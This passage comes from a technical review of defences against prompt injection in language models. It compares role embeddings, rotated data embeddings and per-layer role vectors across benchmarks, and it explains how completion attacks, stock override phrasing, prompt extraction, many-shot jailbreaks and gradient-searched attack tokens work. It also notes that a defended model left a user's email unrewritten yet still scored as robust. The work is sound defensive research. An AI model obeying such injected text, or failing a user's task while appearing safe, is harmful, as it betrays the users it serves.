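The scoring also affects the results on clean examples. In the ISE tests, Wu and colleagues count every output that contains the word "hacked" as a failure. In the StruQ tests, Chen and colleagues read all such outputs and counted only those in which the model had obeyed the order. If the task is to correct the grammar of an email that ends with an order to print the word, a careful correction might repeat that sentence and count as a failure under Wu's rule. The bare order succeeded 6% of the time on the undefended Llama-7B in the StruQ tests, but 34% of the time on the comparable Llama-2-13B in the ISE tests. The models differ, but some of the gap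 may come from copying. Adversarial examples teach a model to leave the injected sentence out of its reply, so part of their large effect may be that the model stops copying injections as well as obeying them.

### Does ISE's gain shrink when the examples improve?

On the intermediate view, role marks should help most when training examples are few or narrow. The fall in ISE's in-domain gain from 15.8 to 0.6 points is weak evidence for this, because robust accuracy with reserved delimiters and adversarial examples was already 99.16%, which left at most 0.84 points for any design to gain.

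The out-of-domain attacks leave more room for improvement. On these attacks, switching from clean to adversarial training examples reduces ISE's gain from 10.3 to 7.3 points but raises the share of remaining failures that ISE prevents. With clean examples, the model with reserved delimiters fails 49.3% of the time, and ISE prevents about a fifth of those failures. With adversarial examples, it fails 17.1% of the time, and ISE prevents more than two fifths. The Llama 2 results therefore don't settle whether better examples make ISE less useful. They do count against the strict missing-data explanation, under which marks should add little when the examples stay the same.

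### ISE did not work with text headings

Wu and colleagues also trained models with ISE and ordinary text headings, which separates the effect of ISE from that of the reserved tokens. This comparison, reported in their appendix, uses 17 in-domain attacks instead of four, many of them completion attacks with slightly altered headings, so the clean scores are lower than in the main table.

| Training examples | Attacks | Text headings | Text headings and ISE | Reserved delimiters | Reserved delimiters and ISE |
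|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17 in-domain | 24.75 | 24.52 | 24.77 | 50.96 |
| Clean | 4 out-of-domain | 47.12 | 48.92 | 50.72 | 61.06 |
| Adversarial | 17 in-domain | 89.96 | 94.60 | 99.66 | 99.83 |
| Adversarial | 4 out-of-domain | 80.53 | 83.41 | 82.93 | 90.26 |

On clean examples, neither delimiter tokens nor ISE alone improves the in-domain score, but using both doubles it. This weakens the architectural explanation, which holds that ordinary models lack an explicit role mark on every token. A model with text headings and ISE has such a mark from the first layer, yet it scores no better than a model without one. In the completion attack that copied the genuine headings, every forged heading carried the vector for data, and the model still obeyed about 95% of the time.

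Wu and colleagues recommend using ISE with reserved delimiters but do not explain why each depends on the other. A pretrained model may have already learned what text headings such as "instruction" and "input" mean, so fine-tuning can rely on those words and leave the role vectors unused. New tokens have no meaning from pretraining, so the role vectors might be more useful while the model is still learning them. However, StruQ gives each new token a copy of the old heading's vector, and if Wu and colleagues did the same, the new tokens would have started with much of the old meaning. The doubling could also be partly due to chance in a single training run. Repeating these four clean runs a few times would test this with little compute.

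With adversarial examples, ISE improves the model with text headings by 4.6 points in-domain and 2.9 out-of-domain. Most of the in-domain gain comes from attacks that forge headings. For example, robust accuracy rises from 70% to 88% when the attacker capitalises the heading words. This fits the idea that a model starts to use its role vectors once the right answer depends on them.

### A shortcut based on position

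The clean-trained model with reserved delimiters scores nearly the same on in-domain and out-of-domain attacks, while the adversarially trained one scores 16 points lower on out-of-domain attacks. Wu and colleagues suggest that adversarial training overfits to the attacks in the training data.

In the adversarial training examples, the injection always comes at the end of the data. With reserved delimiters, the adversarially trained model resisted the bare order 99% of the time when it appeared only at the end, but 68% of the time when a copy also appeared at the beginning. The extra copy is not much more persuasive in itself, since it lowered the clean-trained model's score only from 69% to 66%. The adversarially trained model seems to have learned to ignore a request at the end of the data, rather than a request anywhere in the data. This resembles the position shortcut that Wang and colleagues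 found.

ISE reduced this problem but did not remove it. The model was trained with role vectors and about 16,000 adversarial injections. When the bare order appeared at both ends of the data, the model resisted it in only 76% of tasks, even though every token of the order was marked as data.

Wording also made a difference. When the order at both ends began with a call to ignore previous instructions, the adversarially trained model with reserved delimiters resisted it 96% of the time, against 68% for the bare order, even though the role and positions were the same. On the clean-trained model, the phrase made the attack more successful. StruQ's adversarial examples do not use this phrase, so the adversarially trained model must have generalised from other injections. It may have learned to resist text that sounds like an attack, which Ye and colleagues call attack memorisation.

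### The same test on Llama 3

Wu and colleagues ran a second set of experiments on Llama-3-8B, starting from the pretrained model. They call the benchmark Instruction Hierarchy, after the OpenAI work by Wallace and colleagues. OpenAI could not share its training examples, so Wu and colleagues wrote their own with GPT-4o. Llama 3 already has reserved delimiters, so every comparison is between reserved delimiters alone and reserved delimiters with ISE.

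The comparison uses three training sets. The first consists of UltraChat conversations, and the second also has examples with specific system messages. The third includes attacks, among them 2,000 injections in data and about 2,200 in user messages. The table shows average robust accuracy against the same four attacks when they appear in data.

| Training set | In-domain, delimiters only | In-domain, with ISE | Out-of-domain, delimiters only | Out-of-domain, with ISE |
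|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | 50.2 | 74.6 | 41.6 | 67.3 |
| With system messages | 48.9 | 72.3 | 35.3 | 54.6 |
| With attacks | 77.5 | 82.6 | 59.3 | 67.2 |

These results best support the architectural explanation. When the model is trained on UltraChat alone, which contains no attacks, ISE adds about 25 points. The resulting score is close to the in-domain score of a model trained on attack examples without ISE, and eight points above that model's out-of-domain score.

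These results also fit the intermediate view better than the Llama 2 results do. When training includes attacks, ISE's gain falls from 24.4 to 5.1 points in-domain and from 25.7 to 7.9 out-of-domain. This time the share of failures that ISE prevents also falls, from about half to under a quarter in-domain, and no score is close enough to 100% for a ceiling to explain the drop. The third training set has only about an eighth as many injections in data as the adversarial Alpaca set. That may be why attack examples help less here, and why ISE still adds five points in-domain after adding almost nothing on Llama 2.

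Wu and colleagues repeated the experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. Training on UltraChat with ISE again improved robustness by more than 10 points against prompt injection and prompt extraction, and by about 5 against harmful requests. Llama 3.1 is closely related to Llama 3, so this is only limited evidence that the method works on other models.

### Gains that the role label cannot explain

Some of ISE's gains appear where the role vectors can't help the model tell the user's request from an injected order. Wu and colleagues also put the attacks directly into user messages, in 597 tasks with no data segment, so the request and the order had the same role vector. With UltraChat training, ISE still raised robust accuracy against the bare order from 62.8% to 84.1%. When the order was in the data, and so had a different vector from the request, the gain was slightly smaller, from 64.4% to 82.2%.

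It isn't even clear that a model should resist in the first case. Someone who asks for a recipe and then adds "print exactly hacked" has arguably asked for both. A model that ignores the addition scores higher on robustness, but it may just have become less responsive to requests at the end of a message.

In another test, Wu and colleagues mislabeled the data given to a trained model by assigning its tokens the user vector. This should restore much of the confusion if the model relies on the difference between the two vectors. For the model trained on UltraChat, robust accuracy against the bare order fell from 82.2% to 76.4%. The model without ISE scored 64.4%, so two thirds of ISE's gain remained without the distinction that was supposed to produce it.

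The fall was probably small because most of the UltraChat prompts had no separate data segment, so training rarely used the user and data vectors differently, and the model may have learned similar vectors for both. That leaves the rest of the gain unexplained. For the model trained with attacks, the wrong labels lowered the score from 87.0% to 76.9%, below the 83.7% of the matching model without ISE. This model does seem to depend on the labels, as expected if it learned to use them from the attack examples. But with 208 tasks, a fall of ten points is not reliably different from a fall of six.

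ISE might help in ways unrelated to the boundary between user and data. For example, it marks the model's own output, so a fake reply inside an email lacks the vector a real reply would have. This could explain ISE's large gains against completion attacks, but it couldn't explain a gain against the bare order, which contains no fake reply. A useful control would be to train a model with the same extra vectors assigned to passages at random. The vectors would then no longer indicate a role, so any remaining gain would come from some side effect of adding them.

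### Usefulness and refusal

Widespread refusal doesn't explain the gains from ISE. Wu and colleagues sent their Llama 3 models 691 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and had GPT-4o judge whether each reply addressed the request. ISE raised the compliance rate by about 10% for the model trained on UltraChat and lowered it slightly for the other two. It increased the AlpacaEval win rate for all three training sets, by between 1.5 and 4.6 points.

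But these tests used prompts without injections. A defended model also has to complete the user's task when an injection is present, and counting the word "hacked" doesn't measure whether it did. In one example from Wu and colleagues, the user asks for a more professional version of an email requesting a day off, and the email contains a completion attack. The model without ISE prints "Hacked". The model with ISE warns that someone seems to have taken over the user's account and recommends changing the password. That reply counts as robust even though the model didn't rewrite the email.

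The results for prompt extraction, in which an attacker tries to make the model reveal its system message, have a similar problem. With UltraChat training, ISE raised average robust accuracy against 15 extraction prompts from 70.5% to 97.5%, compared with 91.9% for the ISE model trained on attacks. Wu and colleagues explain that the UltraChat models follow instructions less well, and sometimes print only part of the system message when they comply with an extraction prompt. An attack counts as successful only if the output reproduces at least 90% of the message, so a reply that revealed 80% would count as a successful defence, and 97.5% overstates how well the model protects its system message. Weaker instruction following can't account for all of ISE's improvement over the UltraChat model without it, because the two had nearly the same AlpacaEval score.

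### What the tests left out

The models in both studies had 7 to 13 billion parameters, and Wu and colleagues trained on fewer than 300,000 examples, all of them single exchanges. They also tested ISE on multi-turn conversations, but measured only the quality of the replies. A larger model with more varied training might learn to use its delimiters without role vectors, or might use the vectors better.

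The attacks were also simple. Most tried to make the model print one word, usually unrelated to the user's task. A real injection in an email might ask an assistant to add a recipient to a reply, which looks much more like part of the task. Chen and colleagues found that the attacks their defence handled worst often adapted the injected instruction to the user's request.

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues could not reproduce ISE's gain when they later compared the method with ASIDE.

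## Training comparisons: rotated embeddings for data

ASIDE rotates the embedding of every data token by 90° and leaves instruction tokens unchanged. Zverev and colleagues (ICLR 2026) compared it with reserved delimiters alone and with reserved delimiters plus ISE. They trained all three designs on the same examples, which contained no injections. The comparison therefore shows the effect of each kind of mark when training never penalises a model for obeying instructions in its data.

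### Three versions of six models

Zverev and colleagues started from six pretrained models with 7 to 13 billion parameters: Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B. They avoided models already trained as assistants, because earlier safety training could have affected the results. They fine-tuned standard, ISE and ASIDE versions of each model.

The training set was a cleaned version of Alpaca with about 51,800 tasks and replies written by GPT-4 Turbo. For Llama 3.1, the task went into the system message and the data into the user message. In one example, the system message contains an instruction to add a fitting adjective to a sentence, and the user message contains the sentence "My phone is powerful."

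The standard version was a reasonably strong baseline. Reserved tokens marked the start and end of each block, and a short preamble said that an instruction would follow, paired with an input that gave more context. The preamble did not tell the model to ignore instructions in the input. The messages also kept Alpaca's ordinary text headings, "Instruction" and "Input", which may partly explain the ISE results.

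All versions were trained on the same examples, but two versions of the same model may have had different learning rates or other training settings. For every experiment, the researchers tried several learning rates, batch sizes and warm-up periods, then kept the combination with the lowest error on held-out clean examples.

### Measuring separation

The main test comes from an earlier paper, in which Zverev and colleagues defined how well a model separates instructions from data. Write $g(s, d)$ for the model's distribution of outputs when its task is $s$ and its data is $d$. Now take an extra request $x$, called a probe, and add it either to the data or to the task. The separation score is the average difference between the resulting outputs:

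$$\text{sep}(g) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{D}\big(g(s, x+d),\; g(s+x, d)\big)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is a measure of how much two distributions differ. A model that simply joined its task and data into one text would score zero, because it would receive the same text in both cases.

Nobody can calculate this exactly for a real model because there are too many possible outputs. The researchers therefore chose probes with a one-word answer that is unlikely to appear unless the model answers the probe. In one example, the task is to classify the sentiment of a statement about a disappointing product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has almost certainly answered the probe.

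They call this word the witness, $w$. For each task, $y^I$ is the output with the probe in the instruction and $y^D$ is the output with the probe in the data. The practical scores are

$$\text{SEP} = \frac{\text{number of tasks with } w \in y^I \text{ and } w \notin y^D}{\text{number of tasks with } w \in y^I}, \qquad \text{utility} = \frac{\text{number of tasks with } w \in y^I}{\text{number of tasks}}.$$

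Suppose a model answers the probe in 8 of 10 tasks when the probe is part of the instruction, so its utility is 80%. If it answers 6 of those 8 probes when they are in the data, its SEP score is 2/8, or 25%. Multiplying the two scores gives 20%, the share of all tasks in which the model answered the probe in the instruction and ignored it in the data.

SEP does not count copying an instruction as obeying it, which is an advantage over counting the word "hacked". A model that copies "Tell me what a group of crows is called" into its reply has not written the answer, "murder". But neither score measures whether the model classified the sentiment correctly. The dataset's 9,160 tasks reuse only 100 handwritten pairs of probe and witness, so the results are less certain than they would be with 9,160 independent pairs.

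### ASIDE separates better, and ISE on average does not

The table gives the scores in per cent. The last two columns are the product of SEP and utility, so they show how often a model treated the probe correctly in both places.

| Model | SEP, standard | SEP, ISE | SEP, ASIDE | Utility, standard | Utility, ASIDE | Both correct, standard | Both correct, ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7 | 68.5 | 81.0 | 38.8 | 39.1 | 27 | 32 |
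| Llama 2 13B | 67.3 | 62.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 | 61.9 | 41 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2 | 65.9 | 83.1 | 70.3 | 63.0 | 37 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8 | 41.9 | 64.1 | 71.7 | 72.6 | 30 | 47 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3 | 34.7 | 71.4 | 58.9 | 66.3 | 27 | 47 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.0 | 52.1 | 92.1 | 45.0 | 25.3 | 22 | 23 |

ASIDE raised every model's SEP score by 12 to 44 points, with an average gain of 25. ISE changed the average by only 0.2 points. It raised Llama 3.1's score by 13 points and lowered Qwen3's by 11.

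Fine-tuning on clean examples, which simply put tasks and data under different headers, also improved how well the standard versions separated the two. The six pretrained models started with SEP scores between 33% and 52%, and fine-tuning raised every score, by 14 points on average.

ASIDE did not make the models much less useful for ordinary requests. On AlpacaEval, the ASIDE versions' win rates were between 2.7 points lower and 2.1 points higher than the standard versions'.

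### Mistral's high score

Mistral with ASIDE has the highest SEP score in the table, but its utility fell from 45.0% to 25.3%. SEP counts only the tasks in which the model answered the probe when it was in the instruction, about 4,120 for the standard version and about 2,320 for the ASIDE version. The share of all tasks in which Mistral both answered the probe in the instruction and ignored it in the data hardly changed.

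Part of the rise in the model's SEP score may come from a general reluctance to answer a second question. The standard version answered 52% of the counted probes when they were in the data. If the model had become less likely to answer probes in both the instructions and the data, by the same proportion as its utility fell, that 52% would have dropped to about 29%. This would have raised its SEP score from 48% to 71% without any better recognition of roles. The remaining 21 points of the rise are harder to explain this way.

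Zverev and colleagues attribute the fall in utility to a brittle measure. They point out that the pretrained model without instruction tuning had Mistral's highest utility, 48.5%, and that ASIDE slightly raised Mistral's AlpacaEval win rate. But AlpacaEval mostly measures how well a model handles ordinary requests. A model can do that well and still drop the second of two requests, the failure that matters for SEP. Mistral's 92.1% is therefore weak evidence for rotation, and the other five models provide a better test.

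### Attacks on the trained models

The researchers then attacked the same models in eight tests. Four used indirect injections, drawn from BIPIA and StruQ. The BIPIA benchmark hides malicious instructions in emails, web pages, tables, text to be summarised and code, and the researchers used only the attacks whose success a program could check. They ran the StruQ attacks in the same in-domain and out-of-domain versions as Wu and colleagues. In the other four tests, the injection came from a user trying to make the model break its system instructions.

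The table shows attack success rates in per cent, averaged over the six models, so lower is better.

| Test | Type | Standard | ISE | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | Indirect | 15 | 12 | 5 |
| BIPIA, code | Indirect | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| StruQ, in-domain | Indirect | 46 | 46 | 28 |
| StruQ, out-of-domain | Indirect | 45 | 51 | 36 |
| TensorTrust | Direct | 45 | 47 | 37 |
| Gandalf | Direct | 56 | 53 | 47 |
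| Purple | Direct | 73 | 75 | 70 |
| RuLES | Direct | 72 | 75 | 72 |

ASIDE's most consistent result was on BIPIA's text tasks, where it lowered attack success on all six models. Attack success fell from 19.0% to 4.8% on Llama 2 7B, but only from 18.3% to 14.5% on Qwen2.5. On the code tasks, Llama 2 13B became slightly more vulnerable with ASIDE.

The out-of-domain StruQ average is misleading because almost all of the improvement comes from two models. Attack success fell from 45% to 8% on Qwen3 and from 24% to 11% on Mistral. Across the three Llama models and Qwen2.5, the average fell only from 50% to 49%, and attack success on Llama 2 7B rose from 45% to 50%.

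The Qwen3 result is uncertain too. Zverev and colleagues report averages over three random seeds, and for the standard Qwen3 the standard deviation was 17 points out-of-domain and 29 points in-domain. The in-domain average therefore has a standard error of about 17 points. With ASIDE, the standard deviation was about 3 points on both tests, so rotation may have made Qwen3's behaviour more consistent as well as safer.

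(One of the published in-domain figures also appears to be wrong. The overall table gives an attack success rate of 31.4% for Llama 2 13B with ASIDE, but the results for the four separate attacks imply 37.4%. Correcting this would raise ASIDE's in-domain average from 28% to 29%.)

Among the direct attacks, ASIDE reduced attack success by about 9 points on TensorTrust and Gandalf but made no difference on average on RuLES. On RuLES, attack success rose from 66% to 78% for Llama 3.1 and fell by 5 or 6 points for Mistral and Qwen3.

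### Rotation helped most against fake headings

The results for individual StruQ attacks show where ASIDE's gain comes from. The table gives in-domain robust accuracy (%) for two of the four attacks, the bare instruction to print "hacked" and the completion attack.

| Model | Bare order, standard | Bare order, ASIDE | Completion attack, standard | Completion attack, ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 72.6 | 69.7 | 2.9 | 8.7 |
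| Llama 2 13B | 69.2 | 65.4 | 1.4 | 38.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.4 | 63.9 | 3.4 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.6 | 68.3 | 0.0 | 55.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 58.7 | 97.6 | 58.7 | 76.9 |

All five models resisted the completion attack better with ASIDE, although the two smaller Llama models still failed most of the time. None of the three Llama models resisted the bare order better, and Llama 3.1 did 14.5 points worse. The bare-order result is surprising because a SEP probe is also a plain request in the data, and the same three models ignored probes more often with ASIDE.

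The scoring may explain the conflict, because it counts a reply that only copies the injected sentence as a successful attack. If rotation makes a model more likely to process the injected order as text, the model could copy it more often and obey it less often. Reading the outputs, as Chen and colleagues did for StruQ, would show whether this happened.

### The angle of rotation

Zverev and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3 with eight rotation angles, from 22.5° to 180° in equal steps. The SEP score rose with the angle up to 90°, where it reached 71.4%, and fell at larger angles.

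The peak at 90° fits the idea behind ASIDE, that a network benefits from having instructions and data in different subspaces. A 90° turn produces a vector at right angles to the original. A 180° turn changes the sign of every number in the vector, which moves it farther from the original but keeps it on the same line. Because the results decline after 90°, sheer distance between the two versions of a word can't be what matters.

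The experiment also makes it less likely that rotation works only because it disrupts the pretrained model, which could make the model worse at following commands in its data. A 180° turn also disrupts the vectors severely, but it separated instructions from data less well. Zverev and colleagues ran this experiment only on Qwen3, whose results against the StruQ attacks varied most between seeds, so repeating it on a second model would make the finding more convincing.

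### Why ISE's gain did not reappear

The two studies are directly comparable because both fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on clean Alpaca tasks and used the same StruQ attacks. Wu and colleagues found that adding ISE to reserved delimiters raised robust accuracy by 15.8 points in-domain and 10.3 out-of-domain. In the ASIDE study, the same addition raised it by 1.1 points in-domain and lowered it by 0.3 out-of-domain. Models with reserved delimiters alone had similar scores in both studies, between 45% and 55%.

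The completion attack accounts for much of the difference. ISE raised in-domain robust accuracy against the attack by 33 points in Wu's clean-trained model. In the ASIDE study, Llama 2 13B resisted it 1.4% of the time with or without ISE.

The text headings are a plausible cause. When Wu and colleagues combined ISE with ordinary headings instead of reserved delimiters, its in-domain gain on clean examples disappeared. Zverev and colleagues used reserved tokens but left the words "Instruction" and "Input" in every prompt. Their models could also have relied on these words instead of the role vectors, and the completion attack forges headings like these.

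The role vectors may also have differed. Wu and colleagues gave the model's own output a separate vector, whereas ASIDE's software labels each token as either instruction or data. If the ISE version used the same labels, no separate vector distinguished the model's real replies from fake ones.

Another possible cause is the learning rate. Wu and colleagues always used $2 \times 10^{-5}$, which was the highest of the four options in the ASIDE study. The lowest was $10^{-6}$. With the usual optimisers, each step changes a parameter by roughly the learning rate at most, so at $10^{-6}$ a role vector could move only about a twentieth as far in the same number of steps. A rotation is at full strength from the first step, so it does not depend on the learning rate in this way. Choosing the setting with the lowest error on clean examples also does not favour settings that make the role vectors useful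 against attacks.

The studies also differed in smaller ways. Their training sets contained different replies, and Zverev and colleagues always took the most probable next token in these tests, whereas Wu and colleagues sampled from the probable ones. Neither difference seems likely to remove a gain of 16 points. Chance is a more likely explanation, since Wu and colleagues reported only one training run for each model.

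The ISE implementation was probably not completely broken, because the role vectors did affect performance. On AlpacaEval, the ISE version of all six models scored higher than the standard version, by 2.0 to 7.7 points. Wu and colleagues had found similar gains on Llama 3. ISE improved the quality of ordinary answers in both studies, but its effect on role confusion depended on the set-up.

### Was the architecture responsible?

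Zverev and colleagues conclude that the change in architecture caused the better separation, because nothing in the training examples or objective was designed to produce it. Their own experiment supports this well. Rotation added no parameters, SEP improved in all six models, and the size of the improvement depended on the angle. Removing the rotation from only the injected words made a trained ASIDE model follow them nearly twice as often. If missing data were strictly the cause of role confusion, adding marks without new examples should help little, so these results count against that explanation.

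ISE explicitly marks each token's role from the first layer onward, but on average it didn't change the SEP score. Something more specific about rotation must matter, so the comparisons don't show that the lack of an explicit mark causes role confusion.

Rotation may limit how much of what the model learns about instructions carries over to data. Clean examples teach the model to obey requests written with ordinary vectors. In the standard version, a request in an email uses the same vectors, so the habit of obeying carries over easily. With ASIDE, the request uses rotated vectors, a form the model has never learned to obey, and clean examples teach it only to process text in that form. ISE's small added vector would leave the request close to its familiar form, which would explain why ISE helped less. If this is correct, the gain depends on the rotation and the training examples together,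 as the intermediate view holds.

A larger problem is that no version of any model was trained on adversarial examples. The study shows that rotation helps when training contains no injections, but it can't show whether ASIDE would have kept its lead if the standard model had also seen some. The lead should survive, at least against unfamiliar attacks, if it comes from the architecture, and disappear if it exists only because the training data lacked injections.

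### What adversarial examples did for standard models

The closest evidence comes from the earlier SEP paper. Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned seven chat models, including Llama 3 8B, on 10,000 examples with a probe at the beginning, middle or end of the data. The target was the model's reply without the probe. The examples came from different sources than the SEP test, and many had open-ended probes instead of one-word questions.

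A training method that left the embedding layer unchanged, so that every word still had the same vector in the instruction and in the data, raised average SEP from 37.5% to 94.5%, higher than any ASIDE model reached. A variant that trained the models to prefer the reply without the probe over an answer to the probe reached 96.0%. On this test, then, models learned to separate instructions from data very well without any role mark on individual tokens.

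They paid for it in utility, which fell from 67.8% to 47.7% on average. The product of the two scores allows a rough comparison with ASIDE:

| Model and training | SEP | Utility | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B chat model, no further training | 30.8 | 86.0 | 26 |
| Llama 3 8B chat model, adversarial examples | 97.8 | 49.7 | 49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, standard, clean examples | 53.2 | 70.3 | 37 |
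| Llama 3.1 8B, ASIDE, clean examples | 83.1 | 63.0 | 52 |

Adversarial examples and rotation produced almost the same final result by this measure. The comparison is loose because the first pair began as a finished chat model and the second as a pretrained one. The other chat models also varied widely after the same training. Phi-3-mini was correct both ways in 77% of tasks and Gemma 7B in 12%.

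The fall in utility may come from the choice of examples. The probe was always in the data, and the correct reply always ignored it. A model could fit those examples by ignoring any extra request, wherever it appeared. Average utility stayed at 47.7% even when ordinary instruction examples made up half of the training set. The training set lacked examples with the same kind of extra request in the instruction and a reply that answered it. Wallace and colleagues used a related idea when they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on compatible requests as well as conflicting ones.

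A stronger prompt added little once the models had been trained on adversarial examples. Zverev and colleagues repeated the training on three models with their best prompt template, and average SEP fell by 0.5 points with ordinary fine-tuning and rose by 2.0 with preference training. Before fine-tuning, better prompts raised the average for the seven models from 37.5% to 52.6%. So explicit marking in the prompt seems to matter most when the examples are uninformative, although scores above 90% could not rise much further.

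GPT-4 Turbo did even better without any fine-tuning. A prompt that put the task and the data in labelled blocks and told the model never to follow instructions in the data raised its SEP score from 20.8% to 95.3% and its utility from 83.3% to 96.6%. It was correct both ways in 92% of tasks, far more than any ASIDE model. But GPT-4 helped generate the test, which may have given it an unfair advantage, and OpenAI has not published its architecture. The result still suggests that size and training can matter more on SEP than a rotation does, since the same kind of prompt raised Llama 3 8B's score only to 49.8%.

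To fill the gap, researchers would have to train the standard and ASIDE versions of one pretrained model on the same adversarial examples, with each extra request appearing sometimes in the data and sometimes in the instruction, and test both versions on kinds of injection absent from the training data. Testing on SEP alone would not be enough, because adversarial training already brings standard models close to the maximum SEP score.

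## Training comparisons: role signals in every layer and in token positions

Zverev and colleagues trained their ASIDE models only on clean examples, so their results don't show whether an explicit role mark still helps once training includes attacks. The teams behind most of the designs below did train on attacks. Their designs also put the role signal in a new place, either in every layer, in the attention weights, next to the output, or in the numbers that encode each token's position. If models confuse roles because a mark at the input is too weak by the later layers, these designs should do better than ISE or delimiters on the same examples.

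### Role vectors against many-shot jailbreaks

A many-shot jailbreak is a long user message containing a made-up conversation in which an "assistant" repeatedly does something forbidden. The real request comes at the end, and the model tends to continue the pattern. The attacker needs no reserved tokens, because the made-up speakers can have any labels. This is a form of role confusion, since the model treats the user's text as a record of the assistant's behavior.

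The attack gets stronger in a regular way as the conversation grows. Let $L$ be minus the logarithm of the forbidden reply's probability, so a lower $L$ means a likelier reply. With $n$ demonstrations, $L$ roughly follows a power law:

$$L(n) = C n^{-\alpha}, \qquad \log L = \log C - \alpha \log n.$$

This is a falling straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Researchers who studied the attack found that fine-tuning on correct replies raised the line without making it less steep. If $C$ is 4 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the attacker needs 64 demonstrations to bring $L$ down to 0.5, where the forbidden reply has a probability of about 61%. Doubling $C$ raises the number to 256 demonstrations, which still fit easily into a modern model's input. Halving $\alpha$ instead raises it to 4,096.

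A small interim experiment on Llama 3 tested whether role vectors could change the slope. The researchers used the model's embeddings of the words "user" and "assistant" as the role vectors. In the first version, they added the vector for each token's role to its embedding, scaled to 0.8 times the embedding's length. In the second, they reset the role vector in every layer except the last, at half the length of the token's current vector, and removed any component in the other role's direction. If one layer cancelled the role signal, the next would restore it.

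They fine-tuned both versions on about 2,000 examples using LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of the model's own weights. The examples included many-shot jailbreaks followed by a correct reply, ordinary conversations, and number sequences to continue. They trained a control model the same way but without the role vectors.

Both versions flattened the slope more than the control did, and the per-layer version flattened it most. The control became more vulnerable to conversations in which the assistant insults the user. The researchers suspect this is because another model, Claude, wrote both the insults and much of the training text, so learning Claude's style also made the insults more likely. Adding the vectors without fine-tuning also flattened the slope, but it made correct replies less likely, a side effect that fine-tuning removed.

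Per-layer vectors may have flattened the slope by weakening the model's ability to learn from any pattern in its input, harmful or not. A model should get better at continuing a number sequence as it sees more of it, but the model with per-layer vectors improved more slowly than the control. Input vectors had a smaller effect on both the jailbreaks and the sequences. The researchers blame the small training set and propose using role vectors from the start of instruction tuning, which would test that explanation.

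### A separate role table for each layer

Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, made the per-layer vectors trainable and tested them against prompt injection. Their design, AIR, has a table of role vectors for every layer and another after the last one. If $x_{ij}$ is the vector for token $i$ on entry to layer $j$, and $k_i$ is the token's privilege level, the layer works with

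$$x'_{ij} = x_{ij} + S_j[k_i].$$

Instructions, data and the model's reply each have their own level. For Llama 3.1 8B, the tables contain 33 × 3 × 4,096 numbers, or about 0.005% of the model's parameters. Kariyappa and Suh cite position information as a precedent. Early transformers added it only at the input, while many later ones build it into the attention of every layer and perform better as a result.

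Three pretrained models received the same two rounds of training with delimiters, ISE or AIR. The first round used clean Alpaca tasks. The second used injections, with either supervised fine-tuning or preference training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates a correct reply. In preference training, it sees a reply to the real task and a reply to the injection, and learns to make the first more likely relative to the second.

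Handwritten attacks succeeded too rarely to distinguish the designs. None succeeded more than 1% of the time after the second round, and even models with clean training and no role signal obeyed them at most 3.8% of the time. These rates are far below those in the ISE and ASIDE studies, even though those studies used similar attacks on models trained on clean Alpaca tasks. Only outputs with the exact phrase "hacked!" counted as successes, so the count may have missed some.

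In the informative test, a program with access to the model's weights searched for 100 tokens to put in front of the injected instruction. The table shows this attack's success rate as a percentage.

| Training and role signal | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean examples, no signal | 77.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Supervised, delimiters | 38 | 88 | 77 |
| Supervised, ISE | 48.1 | 36.6 | 19.9 |
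| Supervised, AIR | 4.1 | 22.6 | 11.3 |
| Preference, delimiters | 29.1 | 32 | 13 |
| Preference, ISE | 46.6 | 7.7 | 4 |
| Preference, AIR | 5.2 | 1.6 | 2.8 |

AIR had the lowest rate in all six comparisons, while ISE beat delimiters on the two larger models and lost to them on the smallest. (Kariyappa and Suh say that AIR cut the success rate by a factor of 1.6 to 9.2 compared with the next best design. Their own figures for Llama 3.1 with preference training, 4 and 2.8, give a factor of only 1.4.)

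The training method mattered about as much as the design. On Llama 3.1, adding AIR to supervised fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate from 77% to 11%, and switching to preference training with delimiters alone reduced it to 13%. This comparison understates the benefit of preference training, because the attack program had 200 search steps against preference-trained models and only 50 against the others. A standard network can evidently learn much of this resistance from injected examples, and AIR lowers the success rate further.

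These results conflict with the strict missing-data explanation, since the examples were the same for all three designs. They are less informative about the architectural explanation, because every model with a role signal went through the second round of training. The experiment doesn't show whether AIR would help a model that had seen only clean examples.

AIR reduced usefulness only slightly. Its win rate on ordinary requests stayed close to that of the model without role signals, except for a 4.2% drop on Llama 3.1 with supervised fine-tuning. With preference training, AIR also had the best scores for separation and utility on the SEP test.

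### Depth or strength?

AIR's lead over ISE could also come partly from a larger role signal, since AIR adds role vectors in 33 places and ISE adds one only once. Each transformer layer adds its result to a running vector for the token, so an early role vector is still present later unless something removes it. If the 33 vectors for a role start out random and independent, their sum is about $\sqrt{33} \approx 5.7$ times as long as one of them.

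AIR worked poorly on Qwen2.5 at first, which Kariyappa and Suh attribute to Qwen's much larger intermediate vectors. AIR became more effective when they made the starting role vectors five times as long, a change they also applied to ISE. They did not have the computing power to tune this length further. The Llama models kept the shorter role vectors, so ISE might have done better on them with longer ones.

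The many-shot experiment has the same weakness. Its two versions differed in the strength of the vectors as well as their placement, and only the per-layer version removed the other role's component. A simple control would be to give ISE a single vector with the same norm as AIR's combined signal. If AIR still did better, the reason would have to be that it adds the signal at every layer. This might help because each layer's table can fit the kind of vector that layer processes, or because the repeated signal corrects errors in how earlier layers represent the role.

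### Gates on attention

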